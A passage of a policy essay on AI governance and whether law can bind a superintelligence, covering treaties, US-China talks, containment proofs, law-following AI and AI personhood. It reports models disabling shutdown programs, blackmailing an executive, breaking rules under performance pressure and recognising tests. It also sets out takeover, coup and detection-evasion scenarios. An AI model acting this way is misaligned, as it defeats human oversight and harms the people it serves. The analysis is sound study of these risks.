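The Council of Europe convention on AI is the only one of these that will legally bind states. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. The United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union have signed it, but China has not, and signatories do not become parties until they ratify it. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national security activities and national defence, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which build most frontier models.

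The UN panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its reports must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue covers military AI. A shared account of the evidence could still help governments that do not trust each other's experts, much as the UN's climate panel has.

The United States opposes giving international bodies more power over AI. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council that it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, just before the General Assembly's meetings, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

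### The call for red lines

More than 200 politicians, scientists and other prominent people issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, and to set up a new organisation to enforce these prohibitions. Governments had not reached such an agreement by the start of December 2026.

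The signatories suggested several red lines but did not settle on any. Some would restrict how people use AI, for example by barring them from ordering mass surveillance. Others would restrict what a system does, such as copying itself without authorisation, and developers would have to build systems that refuse to do it even when asked. Leaving the choice open made it easier to collect signatures but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

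A narrow red line may be easier to agree on. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They made a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither country gave up anything it was known to want.

### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under the current arrangements in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi agreed later that month to a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would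 qualify or what information the governments would exchange.

The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a modest channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks one trigger could be an AI agent that enters websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If the portal had been Chinese, OpenAI's break-in at Medicare would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

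Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal duty of this kind for AI developers, so a government could have a working hotline but no incident information to share over it.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced an understanding on military AI, but described it in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the same interview says "no major military operation" should start without a human.

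A general who approves an offensive satisfies the narrower version even if software then picks every target, whereas the broader version could require a human to take part in each strike. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, so no published text settles which version was meant. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account from the Chinese state agency Xinhua in which Xi speaks only in general terms about keeping AI under human control.

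Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under these conditions, the two governments may exchange warnings about accidents, but they are far from ready to run a laboratory together.

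### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the powers. The G20 is a sensible forum for this, because the United States and China are both members. But its leaders work by consensus and cannot make binding law, and its 2019 AI principles are expressly non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is encouraged by an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no discussion of AI governance in terms of competition or rivalry. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because the same governments were competing over chips and models for much of that time.

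The G20's priorities also depend on who holds its presidency. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in North Carolina in September under the American presidency, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Burnham wants the British presidency to secure agreement on the guardrails he proposed in November, but acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times.

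Technical standards may matter more than the compact. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to propose some before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK. If governments agreed on how to test a model, each could write the same test into its own law without creating a world regulator.

Banking regulation developed in a similar way. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, has no power to make law, yet more than 100 countries have adopted versions of its 1988 standards on how much capital banks must hold. They did so partly through persuasion and partly under pressure from the United States and Britain. Those two countries had agreed on joint rules in 1987, and foreign banks faced the prospect of having to meet them to do business in New York and London. For frontier AI, the United States and China are the governments best placed to apply that kind of pressure.

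## Whether legal enforcement still works after superintelligence

Foreign banks accepted the rules of New York and London because they had business there to lose and could not make the regulators back down. A superintelligence might have nothing similar to lose, and it might be able to make regulators back down. How much it differs from a bank in these respects depends on whose orders it follows, including an order to stop.

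### Three situations that "after" can mean

After superintelligence, one company or state might control the only superintelligent system, several rivals might each control one, or humans might not control any. Suppose a court orders such a system to be shut down.

| Who commands the system | Who receives the order | What the court could compel | What would defeat the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its directors and engineers | Shutdown, surrender of the weights, fines, prison | The company has already used the system to protect itself from the state |
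| One government | Ministers and officials | Whatever officials are willing to obey | The government no longer needs people who might refuse its orders |
| Several rivals | Each holder within the court's jurisdiction | Shutdown, if the state is stronger than that holder | One rival gets far ahead, or the rivals combine against everyone else |
| Nobody | The people who supply the system with power, chips, money and labour | An end to those supplies | The system no longer needs these people, or has persuaded them to help it |

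No court can compel a foreign government that commands its own system, so other states would have to rely on retaliation. One situation can also turn into another. A company may believe it commands its system until it gives an order the system does not follow. Rivals may let their systems act faster than people can check, and so lose command without deciding to give it up.

### If nobody commands the system

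Chesterman points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that a state can compel obedience. One argument is that law would therefore fail against an uncontrolled superintelligence.

- To enforce a law, officials must detect a breach, attribute it to somebody, threaten a penalty that the offender fears, and have enough force to impose it.
- A superintelligence could defeat each of these.
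- Therefore the law would bind it only if it chose to comply.

Detection would be harder. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973, which overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. An AI takeover might likewise produce few detectable signs and leave little time to prepare. But Allende had a warning when a tank regiment tried to overthrow him that June. By September he lacked soldiers who would obey him, so detecting the coup would not have been enough to stop it. An AI system would have to hide its preparations from everyone who watches its computers, accounts and network traffic. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody knows whether it would avoid them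 entirely.

Attribution matters less than the argument implies. Castel and Castel warn that victims might find it impossible to attribute a machine's acts to a state that no longer controlled it. That is a serious obstacle to compensation, but officials can stop a system without knowing who is to blame, as long as they know which computers to switch off.

Ordinary penalties would mean little to a machine, but the threat of a shutdown might influence it, because it could pursue hardly any goal once switched off. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, suggests another possible source of influence. He expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to buy data, license inventions and recover what others owe them. A system that relied on contracts might respond to the threat that courts would refuse to enforce them. Both threats would stop working once the system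 could prevent a shutdown and take what it needed.

Enforcing the law against a superintelligence would depend mainly on force. At first, it would run on chips people had made and electricity people supplied, so soldiers could cut the power. If it had copied itself into thousands of data centres, governments in many countries would have to switch off computers that hospitals and banks need. If machines could also run the power stations and chip factories, people might no longer control anything it needs.

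The conclusion that legal enforcement would fail is probably right about a superintelligence that no longer needs people, unless its developers had successfully built it to comply. It is too pessimistic about the period when the system still needs people and would have to overcome every obstacle before anyone reacted. But officials might not know when that period was about to end.

### How the law restrains those stronger than its officials

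One reply is that courts already restrain companies and governments far more capable than any judge. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes that incriminated him. Nixon commanded the armed forces and the court had no troops, but he complied and resigned sixteen days after the ruling. Congress could remove him, he depended on officials who might have deserted him, and prosecutors and journalists were watching him.

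These restraints work because powerful organisations consist of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that police and soldiers can refuse particular orders, and that a government can't antagonise them too much because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Automating the police and army would weaken both checks, and a superintelligence that employed nobody would not face them at all. A company with 10,000 employees probably has some who might testify against it, but 10,000 copies of one model may include none, because whatever leads one copy to conceal a crime will probably affect the others too.

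The reply is therefore much stronger when rivals hold different systems, or when a system still depends on many people, than when a single machine operates independently. Lawmakers could preserve some of this division of control by requiring human operators at several sites, each with the power to refuse.

Another reply is that enforcers could use AI too. An auditor can find false entries in a bank's books without being a better trader than its bankers, and a well-tested weaker system might detect misconduct by a stronger one. But if nobody knows how to make the stronger system obey, nobody can safely rely on an equally strong one to police it, and a weaker one may miss whatever the stronger one hides. Kolt expects superhuman enforcement to both strengthen and undermine institutions based on the rule of law. It would help the police catch criminals, but it would also give whoever controlled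 the enforcement systems great power over everyone else.

### What the containment proof shows

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

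Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some control strategy would stop it whenever it was going to harm humans and let it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that determines whether a given program, with a given input, will cause harm, and they prove that no checker can do this correctly for every program and input.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
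3. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and never reaches the harmful step if T runs forever.
4. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether T finishes by checking the new program for harm.
5. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and finish if it found one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and mathematicians failed to prove it for centuries. To judge whether the new program was harmful, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

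The proof shows that no single checker can be right about every program and input, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

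Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. If so, no checker could correctly sort all the inputs to that one machine into harmful and harmless. CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

The definition of containment is also stricter than a law needs to be, because it requires the checker to let every harmless program run. A regulator can instead refuse permission whenever the developer fails to demonstrate safety, and accept that this will block some harmless systems. The proof does not rule out a cautious checker, although such a checker might approve very few systems.

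The law also does not normally require certainty. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca compared the problem to asking whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, and states still find criminal law useful. But a single error in checking a superintelligence could be far worse than a single crime, and the proof does not show how low an error rate engineers could achieve.

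*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from components already proven to be safe and ensuring that it always finishes running. An earlier version by Melo and colleagues describes a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter needs an exact definition of "unacceptable", which nobody has. Running the model in a loop, as agents do, can also break the guarantee. Testing every input instead is infeasible, because a 40-character message of 8 bits per character has 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possible forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

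Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that when a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. He adds that a second AI could not solve this by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs supervision. He concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in the relevant sense, can have lasting safety certificates. That conclusion seems too strong, because his theorem also concerns all systems at once, and engineers might still prove that a particular change is safe. But his argument is a good reason for any legal approval to lapse when the system changes.

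### Legal limits on whoever commands a superintelligence

If people control a superintelligence, they may use it to put themselves beyond the law. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their next system and gradually begin to use it to gain power. Unlike a traditional coup, this would not require many conspirators. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on systems secretly loyal to a small group. They consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially once those leaders have replaced their employees with AI.

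Company law is a weak restraint on such leaders, because directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. But only shareholders with a large enough stake, normally at least 2%, can sue to enforce that duty. A legislature could let an attorney general or a regulator sue as well.

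The directors' power over the chief executive may also depend on the staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. The employees could instead have used their influence against him. If AI did their work, they would have little influence.

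A government would find it hard to discipline a company from which it rented its most capable AI systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI can in some cases bypass the state in every role except that of customer.

Public custody would make it harder for a company to escape the law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material, and private ownership became legal only in 1964. Congress could similarly give a public body custody of a superintelligence's weights, although the Constitution would require compensation if this amounted to taking the company's property. But public custody would increase the danger that a government uses the system to escape the law.

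In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he returned them. A president with an obedient superintelligence might not need to obey such a ruling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leader could build an automated army and police force that follow orders with total loyalty, and that people already in power could use them for a "self-coup".

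Existing legal limits may also fail to cover software. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the US armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. A president who gave the same work to a civilian agency's AI agents might not violate the Act. Congress would do better to forbid particular uses, such as interfering with elections, courts or political opponents, whichever agency owns the system.

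Dividing the keys to the system among several institutions would help enforce such limits. Suppose the executive, the legislature, the courts, a technical agency and an independent auditor each hold a key, and starting the system takes three keys. Two corrupt keyholders could not start it by themselves, and two who refused to cooperate could not stop the other three from starting it. Any one keyholder should be able to shut the system down, since a mistaken shutdown is usually much easier to reverse than a mistaken start.

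Obligations to other states are the hardest to enforce against a state with the only superintelligence. The UN Charter would still forbid it from attacking others, but perhaps nobody could stop it. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have some influence as long as it needed Taiwanese chips and Dutch chip-making machines. If several states had superintelligence, each could threaten to retaliate in kind if another broke its obligations. They could also agree to stop other states from acquiring it, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states would therefore have to secure inspection rights and a share in decisions before anyone has superintelligence, while the states likely to get it still want something from them.

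### The timing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects all these rules. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and doctors soon warned about it, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, didn't stop until 2021.

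Governments acted late on leaded petrol but still had the power to act. They might not have that power over a superintelligence, so waiting for better knowledge is much more dangerous. But early rules can be wrong too, so Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct later. A temporary suspension fits that recommendation better than either permission to proceed or a permanent ban.

A simple calculation shows how little knowledge a suspension may require. Let p be the chance that a warning is genuine, L the loss if it is genuine and nobody acts, and C the cost of a needless suspension. If suspension would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile on average when

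p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is 100 times C, officials should suspend the system whenever p is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. They don't need to be confident that the danger is real. But most suspensions would then be false alarms, so the law would need to keep them short and perhaps compensate developers who had followed the rules.

### Rules that cannot wait

Some rules would have to be in force before anyone built a superintelligence, because afterwards lawmakers might have been deceived, overpowered or bribed.

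A shutdown power that depends on a minister noticing a danger would fail if the AI system hid the danger. A safer rule would make permission to operate expire every 30 days unless two separate bodies renewed it, and would require equipment in the data centre to cut the power when permission expired. A system that disabled or distracted the officials would then cause its own shutdown. It might still persuade them to renew, so neither body should rely on the system for advice. Unauthorised copying or self-modification should end the permission immediately.

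The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect their most capable models, but it doesn't limit how many copies of the weights they may keep. Officials need a record of every copy and its location from the day training begins.

**Succession of authority.** The law must settle who may command the system if a chief executive dies or a government loses an election. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January, and the president's key to the system should stop working then. The law also needs a special rule for bankruptcy, because without one a court might have to sell a superintelligence's weights to the highest bidder. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data were among the assets for sale.

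Legislators who ban superintelligence should set the conditions for lifting the ban before anybody wants to build one. Otherwise, the developer will help to write them, possibly with advice from its most capable AI. The conditions should specify how much evidence is enough to show that people can control the system, name independent judges of that evidence, and exclude the system's own assurances from it.

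A holder could also try to change these rules instead of breaking them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a group with a temporary lead could use its influence over national and international regulation to make its power last. Legislators could make the rules impossible to repeal, but then nobody could correct a badly chosen trigger. Sweden's way of amending its constitution is a better model. Parliament must normally approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between, which gives voters time to object and to replace the people who proposed it.

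## Legal duties built into AI systems, and legal personality

If nobody can force a superintelligence to obey the law, lawmakers might still get it to obey willingly. They could require developers to build legal duties into it, or they could make it a legal person, with rights that give it something to lose.

### Why Asimov's laws do not help

Castel and Castel recommended two of Asimov's laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first.

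Suppose a doctor orders a hospital robot to give a cancer patient chemotherapy. The drug will injure healthy tissue, so the first law forbids the robot to give it. But the untreated cancer will probably kill the patient, so the first law also forbids withholding the drug. The doctor's order doesn't resolve the conflict, because the first law overrides the second. If the patient refuses treatment, the first law still gives the robot a reason to treat the patient by force.

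Medical law deals with all of this. A doctor may cause some harm for a greater benefit if the patient consents, a competent adult may refuse, and a court can decide doubtful cases. Asimov's laws contain no such exceptions and provide for no court. Human-rights norms, which the Castels also wanted to build in, would fill some of these gaps, but a programmer would still have to work out how a machine should apply them.

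### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of existing human laws. Such an agent would do what its user wants but refuse to break the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that helps its user and seems safe. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Today's models can read statutes and judgments directly, so a developer could train an agent to follow the law in general, including laws passed after its training.

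Suppose a White House official tells an AI agent at the US tax service to audit a journalist. A 1998 statute forbids White House staff to make such requests and requires any tax service employee who receives one to report it. A law-following agent would refuse, while an AI henchman would open the audit if it expected nobody to find out.

The example also shows a gap in the law, because the duty to report applies to an "officer or employee", and software is neither. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Law-Grounding Problem". As long as the law binds only persons, an AI told to follow it has no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, as "legal actors" with duties but no rights of their own.

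In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for a model. An association of flat owners, for example, is not a legal person but can sue and be sued. However, its members can pay its debts, whereas an AI agent has no members, so people would need duties too.

Under the rules O'Keefe and colleagues sketch, developers would have to take reasonable care to make their agents law-following. Anyone who deployed a henchman could be strictly liable, and knowingly possessing or using one could be a violation. They want agents to pass a test before a government agency may deploy them, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. They are less sure about private companies, where a general approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

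All this is still a proposal. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cautions that participants may disagree with many of the ideas it records.

### Which laws count, and who interprets them

O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, because it matters much more that an agent refuses to help with a murder than that it never jaywalks. They also accept that an agent should sometimes run a legal risk, since a business could hardly use one that refused every action whose legality a lawyer might question.

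An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law could reach eccentric conclusions, and thousands of copies might act on them at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, excluding the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an action lawful. But courts are unlikely ever to consider many of the rules that bind the US executive, and the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. Requiring agents to accept those interpretations would let a president remove their objections to an illegal order by issuing a memorandum, while allowing agents to reject them would let software overrule an elected official.

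Judges would gain power too, because one ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

Current models are fairly good at legal argument. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which AI-written submissions were entered anonymously in the Jessup moot court, an international law competition. They earned average to superior scores, with some close to perfect, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In a second experiment, however, by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but did not use that method to reach their own answers. Instead, they searched the literature generally and relied on unsuitable sources, such as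 reports by nonprofits. An auditor who read only an agent's written reasoning could therefore approve a decision that the agent had reached in some other way.

### When laws conflict or are unjust

Lawyers have rules for resolving conflicts between laws within one country, such as preferring a constitution to a statute, but there is often no agreed ranking between the laws of different countries. An American court might order a company to hand over data stored in Ireland while European law forbids the transfer. An AI agent that refuses to make the transfer complies with European law but still breaches the court order. The best design is probably for the agent to leave things as they are and refer the conflict to a human lawyer.

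Unjust laws are a harder problem. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 commanded citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and an agent that always followed the law would have helped. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than values chosen by an AI company. They add that agents may also need moral reasoning, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. This defence is reasonable in a democracy but much weaker in a dictatorship, where law-following agents would replace the clerks and police officers who sometimes ignore violations.

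A partial remedy would be to build agents that refuse to do what the law forbids but need not do everything it commands. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, such an agent could have refused to help search for people who had escaped slavery, but it would also have refused to hide them, because the Act prohibited that.

### An order to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to governments. A state's AI agents would carry out its instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. The paper would attribute the agents' actions to the state that deployed them and, unlike O'Keefe and colleagues, does not treat the AI itself as having legal duties.

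Suppose two states have agreed by treaty not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and their agents must refuse any action with more than a 5% chance of breaching the treaty. One government orders the agent that runs its data centres to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To get around the limit, the government splits the training into four runs of 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, each continuing from the weights of the last. The agent might apply the paper's steps as follows.

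1. It recognises that the plan may breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant article and two possible readings. The limit could apply to each run or to all the training that goes into one model.
3. Because the text is unclear, it consults the treaty's arbitration body, which has ruled that linked runs count together.
4. It puts the chance of a breach at 95%, far above the permitted 5%.
5. It refuses, and offers to train a smaller model within the limit.

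The government could then tell its engineers to start the runs by hand, or use an agent without the restriction. The other state would therefore need to know that every agent with access to the data centre followed the treaty, and that nobody had altered any of them. The paper suggests that treaty-following agents could make inspections less intrusive, but inspectors would still have to examine the software, which may be just as secret as the work it does.

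Treaty-following agents also offer a smaller benefit that seems more certain. An AI henchman might breach a treaty without orders because it expected its government to gain, and other governments could not tell this from a deliberate violation by that government. A state whose agents reliably followed treaties would not face that suspicion.

### Do current models obey rules that obstruct their task?

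An AI system that knows a rule may still break it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, first released in December 2025, Miles Li and colleagues gave 12 models 40 simulated work tasks, each with a performance target that an agent could meet by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Some versions of the tasks ordered the agent to reach the target, while others only put pressure on it. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in 30 to 50% of cases. The lowest rate was 1.3% and the highest was 71.4%, and the model with the highest rate was also one of the most capable. When the researchers asked them separately, models often judged their own actions to be wrong.

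Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested a simpler rule in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model worked through easy mathematics problems until a message warned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. Some models disabled the shutdown program despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, in one case in 97% of trials. The results varied widely between models and with the wording and position of the instruction.

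Human workers are not perfectly obedient either, but they seem more reluctant to cheat on request. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people delegated tasks to human or AI agents, and the AI agents were much more likely to cheat when asked. OpenAI's break-ins in 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial tests.

The 1.3% result is encouraging because it shows that a capable model can follow rules under pressure most of the time, but it does not show that a superintelligence would. The tests put 2025 models in invented situations, and models may behave differently when they notice a test. In a blackmail experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. A superintelligence would probably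 recognise tests more often, so a good score would be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them.

Even if the result isn't gamed, a system that breaks no rules in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true violation rate of about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system making a million similar decisions a day could break the law about 3,000 times daily.

### Personality as a convenience and as something owed

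Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for granting it. The instrumental reason is convenience. A company can own a factory and be liable for its debts even as its shareholders change, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person so that human guardians could protect it. The inherent reason is that a being is entitled to legal recognition because of what it is, as every human is.

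Convenience is a weak argument for giving AI legal personality at present, because American law on electronic transactions already lets software make contracts for its owner without being a legal person. Comparing AI to companies is also misleading, because a company consists of people, and a court can trace its decisions to them.

The inherent argument for legal personality depends on whether an AI has experiences or interests of its own. Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in any current system and warns against inferring it from fluent speech. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot he describes as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. If the evidence were uncertain, legislators could protect AI systems without making them legal persons, much as cruelty laws protect animals that remain property.

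In 2014, a New York court refused to recognise a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Critics replied that babies, who are legal persons, cannot bear them either. Under the court's test, an AI that follows the law might have a better claim to personality than a chimpanzee or a baby, which is a good reason not to base inherent personality on the ability to obey the law.

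Chesterman concludes that most states could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should do so now. He sets out four ways the law might develop.

- States could reserve personality for humans and their institutions.
- They could make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could let AI act for humans in limited fields, such as trading, but never in its own name.
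- They could agree on an international charter, so that no country grants or denies recognition alone.

He would reconsider if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. But a superintelligence could probably imitate all three, and would have a strong incentive to do so if legal rights depended on them.

### Laws that forbid AI personality

Several American states have chosen Chesterman's first option. Statutes in force in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) rule out legal personality for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from owning property or managing companies. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it advised against giving AI legal personality.

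Ohio's rule on managing companies addresses a possible loophole. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company could adopt an agreement binding it to follow an algorithm's decisions, and that its last human member could then leave. The AI would then control a company, which is a legal person, without being a legal person itself. Courts have not settled whether this works.

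None of these laws would necessarily prevent a legislature from imposing duties on AI agents, because O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose giving the agents rights or legal personality.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), one that does not depend on whether AI is conscious. They consider AI systems that pursue their own goals and are powerful enough to threaten people. They argue that without rights, such a system has no lawful way to pursue its goals, and its owner may shut it down or retrain it at any time. It therefore has a reason to attack first. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to shut it down first.

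The numbers below are only illustrative. In each pair, the first number is the outcome's value to humans and the second is its value to the AI.

| Humans | AI | Without rights | With rights to contract and own property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Attack | Attacks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

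Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other keeps the peace, attacking yields 4 instead of 3, and if the other attacks, it yields 1 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1 each, although both would prefer peace.

Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages let the two sides trade. Trade raises each side's value from peace by 3, to 6, while a successful attack yields only 4 and destroys the attacker's trading partner.

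Rights do not guarantee peace, however. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If p is the chance that the other side keeps the peace, peace is the better choice when

6p > 4p + (1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than one third. Some trust has to exist before the rights can do any good.

### Would a superintelligence still gain from trade?

Salib and Goldstein's argument works only if humans have something worth buying. The economic principle of comparative advantage partly answers this concern, because it makes trade worthwhile even for someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 inspections in an hour, while a human can produce one design or carry out one inspection. The AI gives up ten designs for each inspection it carries out, while the human gives up only one. If the AI trades the human five designs for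 an inspection, both gain.

But comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than leaving the other party alone, not that it is better than taking the other party's resources. Suppose the land and energy that support the human for an hour could run the AI for one extra minute. In that minute the AI would produce about 17 designs, more than the ten the human's inspection saves it. The AI would do better without the human, even if the human worked for nothing.

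The decline of horses is a discouraging precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but for most owners they were no longer worth the cost of feeding.

In the table, an AI that expects peace from humans will keep the peace only while peace with trade is worth more to it than a successful attack. As the AI becomes more capable, it needs less of what humans sell, and an attack becomes more likely to succeed. If trade adds only 0.5, peace is worth 3.5 to the AI and attack is worth 4, so it would attack even if humans had kept every promise. Rights therefore seem most useful for systems roughly as capable as people, and least reliable for a superintelligence that no longer needs to trade with humans.

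Legal rights could still matter in the meantime. An AI that could earn money and enforce its contracts would have less reason to hide its goals, so people might learn about those goals while they could still respond. An AI that valued keeping promises for its own sake might also stay peaceful for longer than the payoffs alone would give it reason to, but the peace would then depend on its values rather than its rights.

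### Objections to making AI a person

Legal personality for AI systems could protect their developers from liability. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident. Suppose a developer sets up an AI agent as a legal person with $10,000 of its own, and the agent causes $5 million of damage. The victim could recover only 0.2% of the loss from the agent. Legislators could prevent this by requiring insurance and keeping the developer liable alongside the AI.

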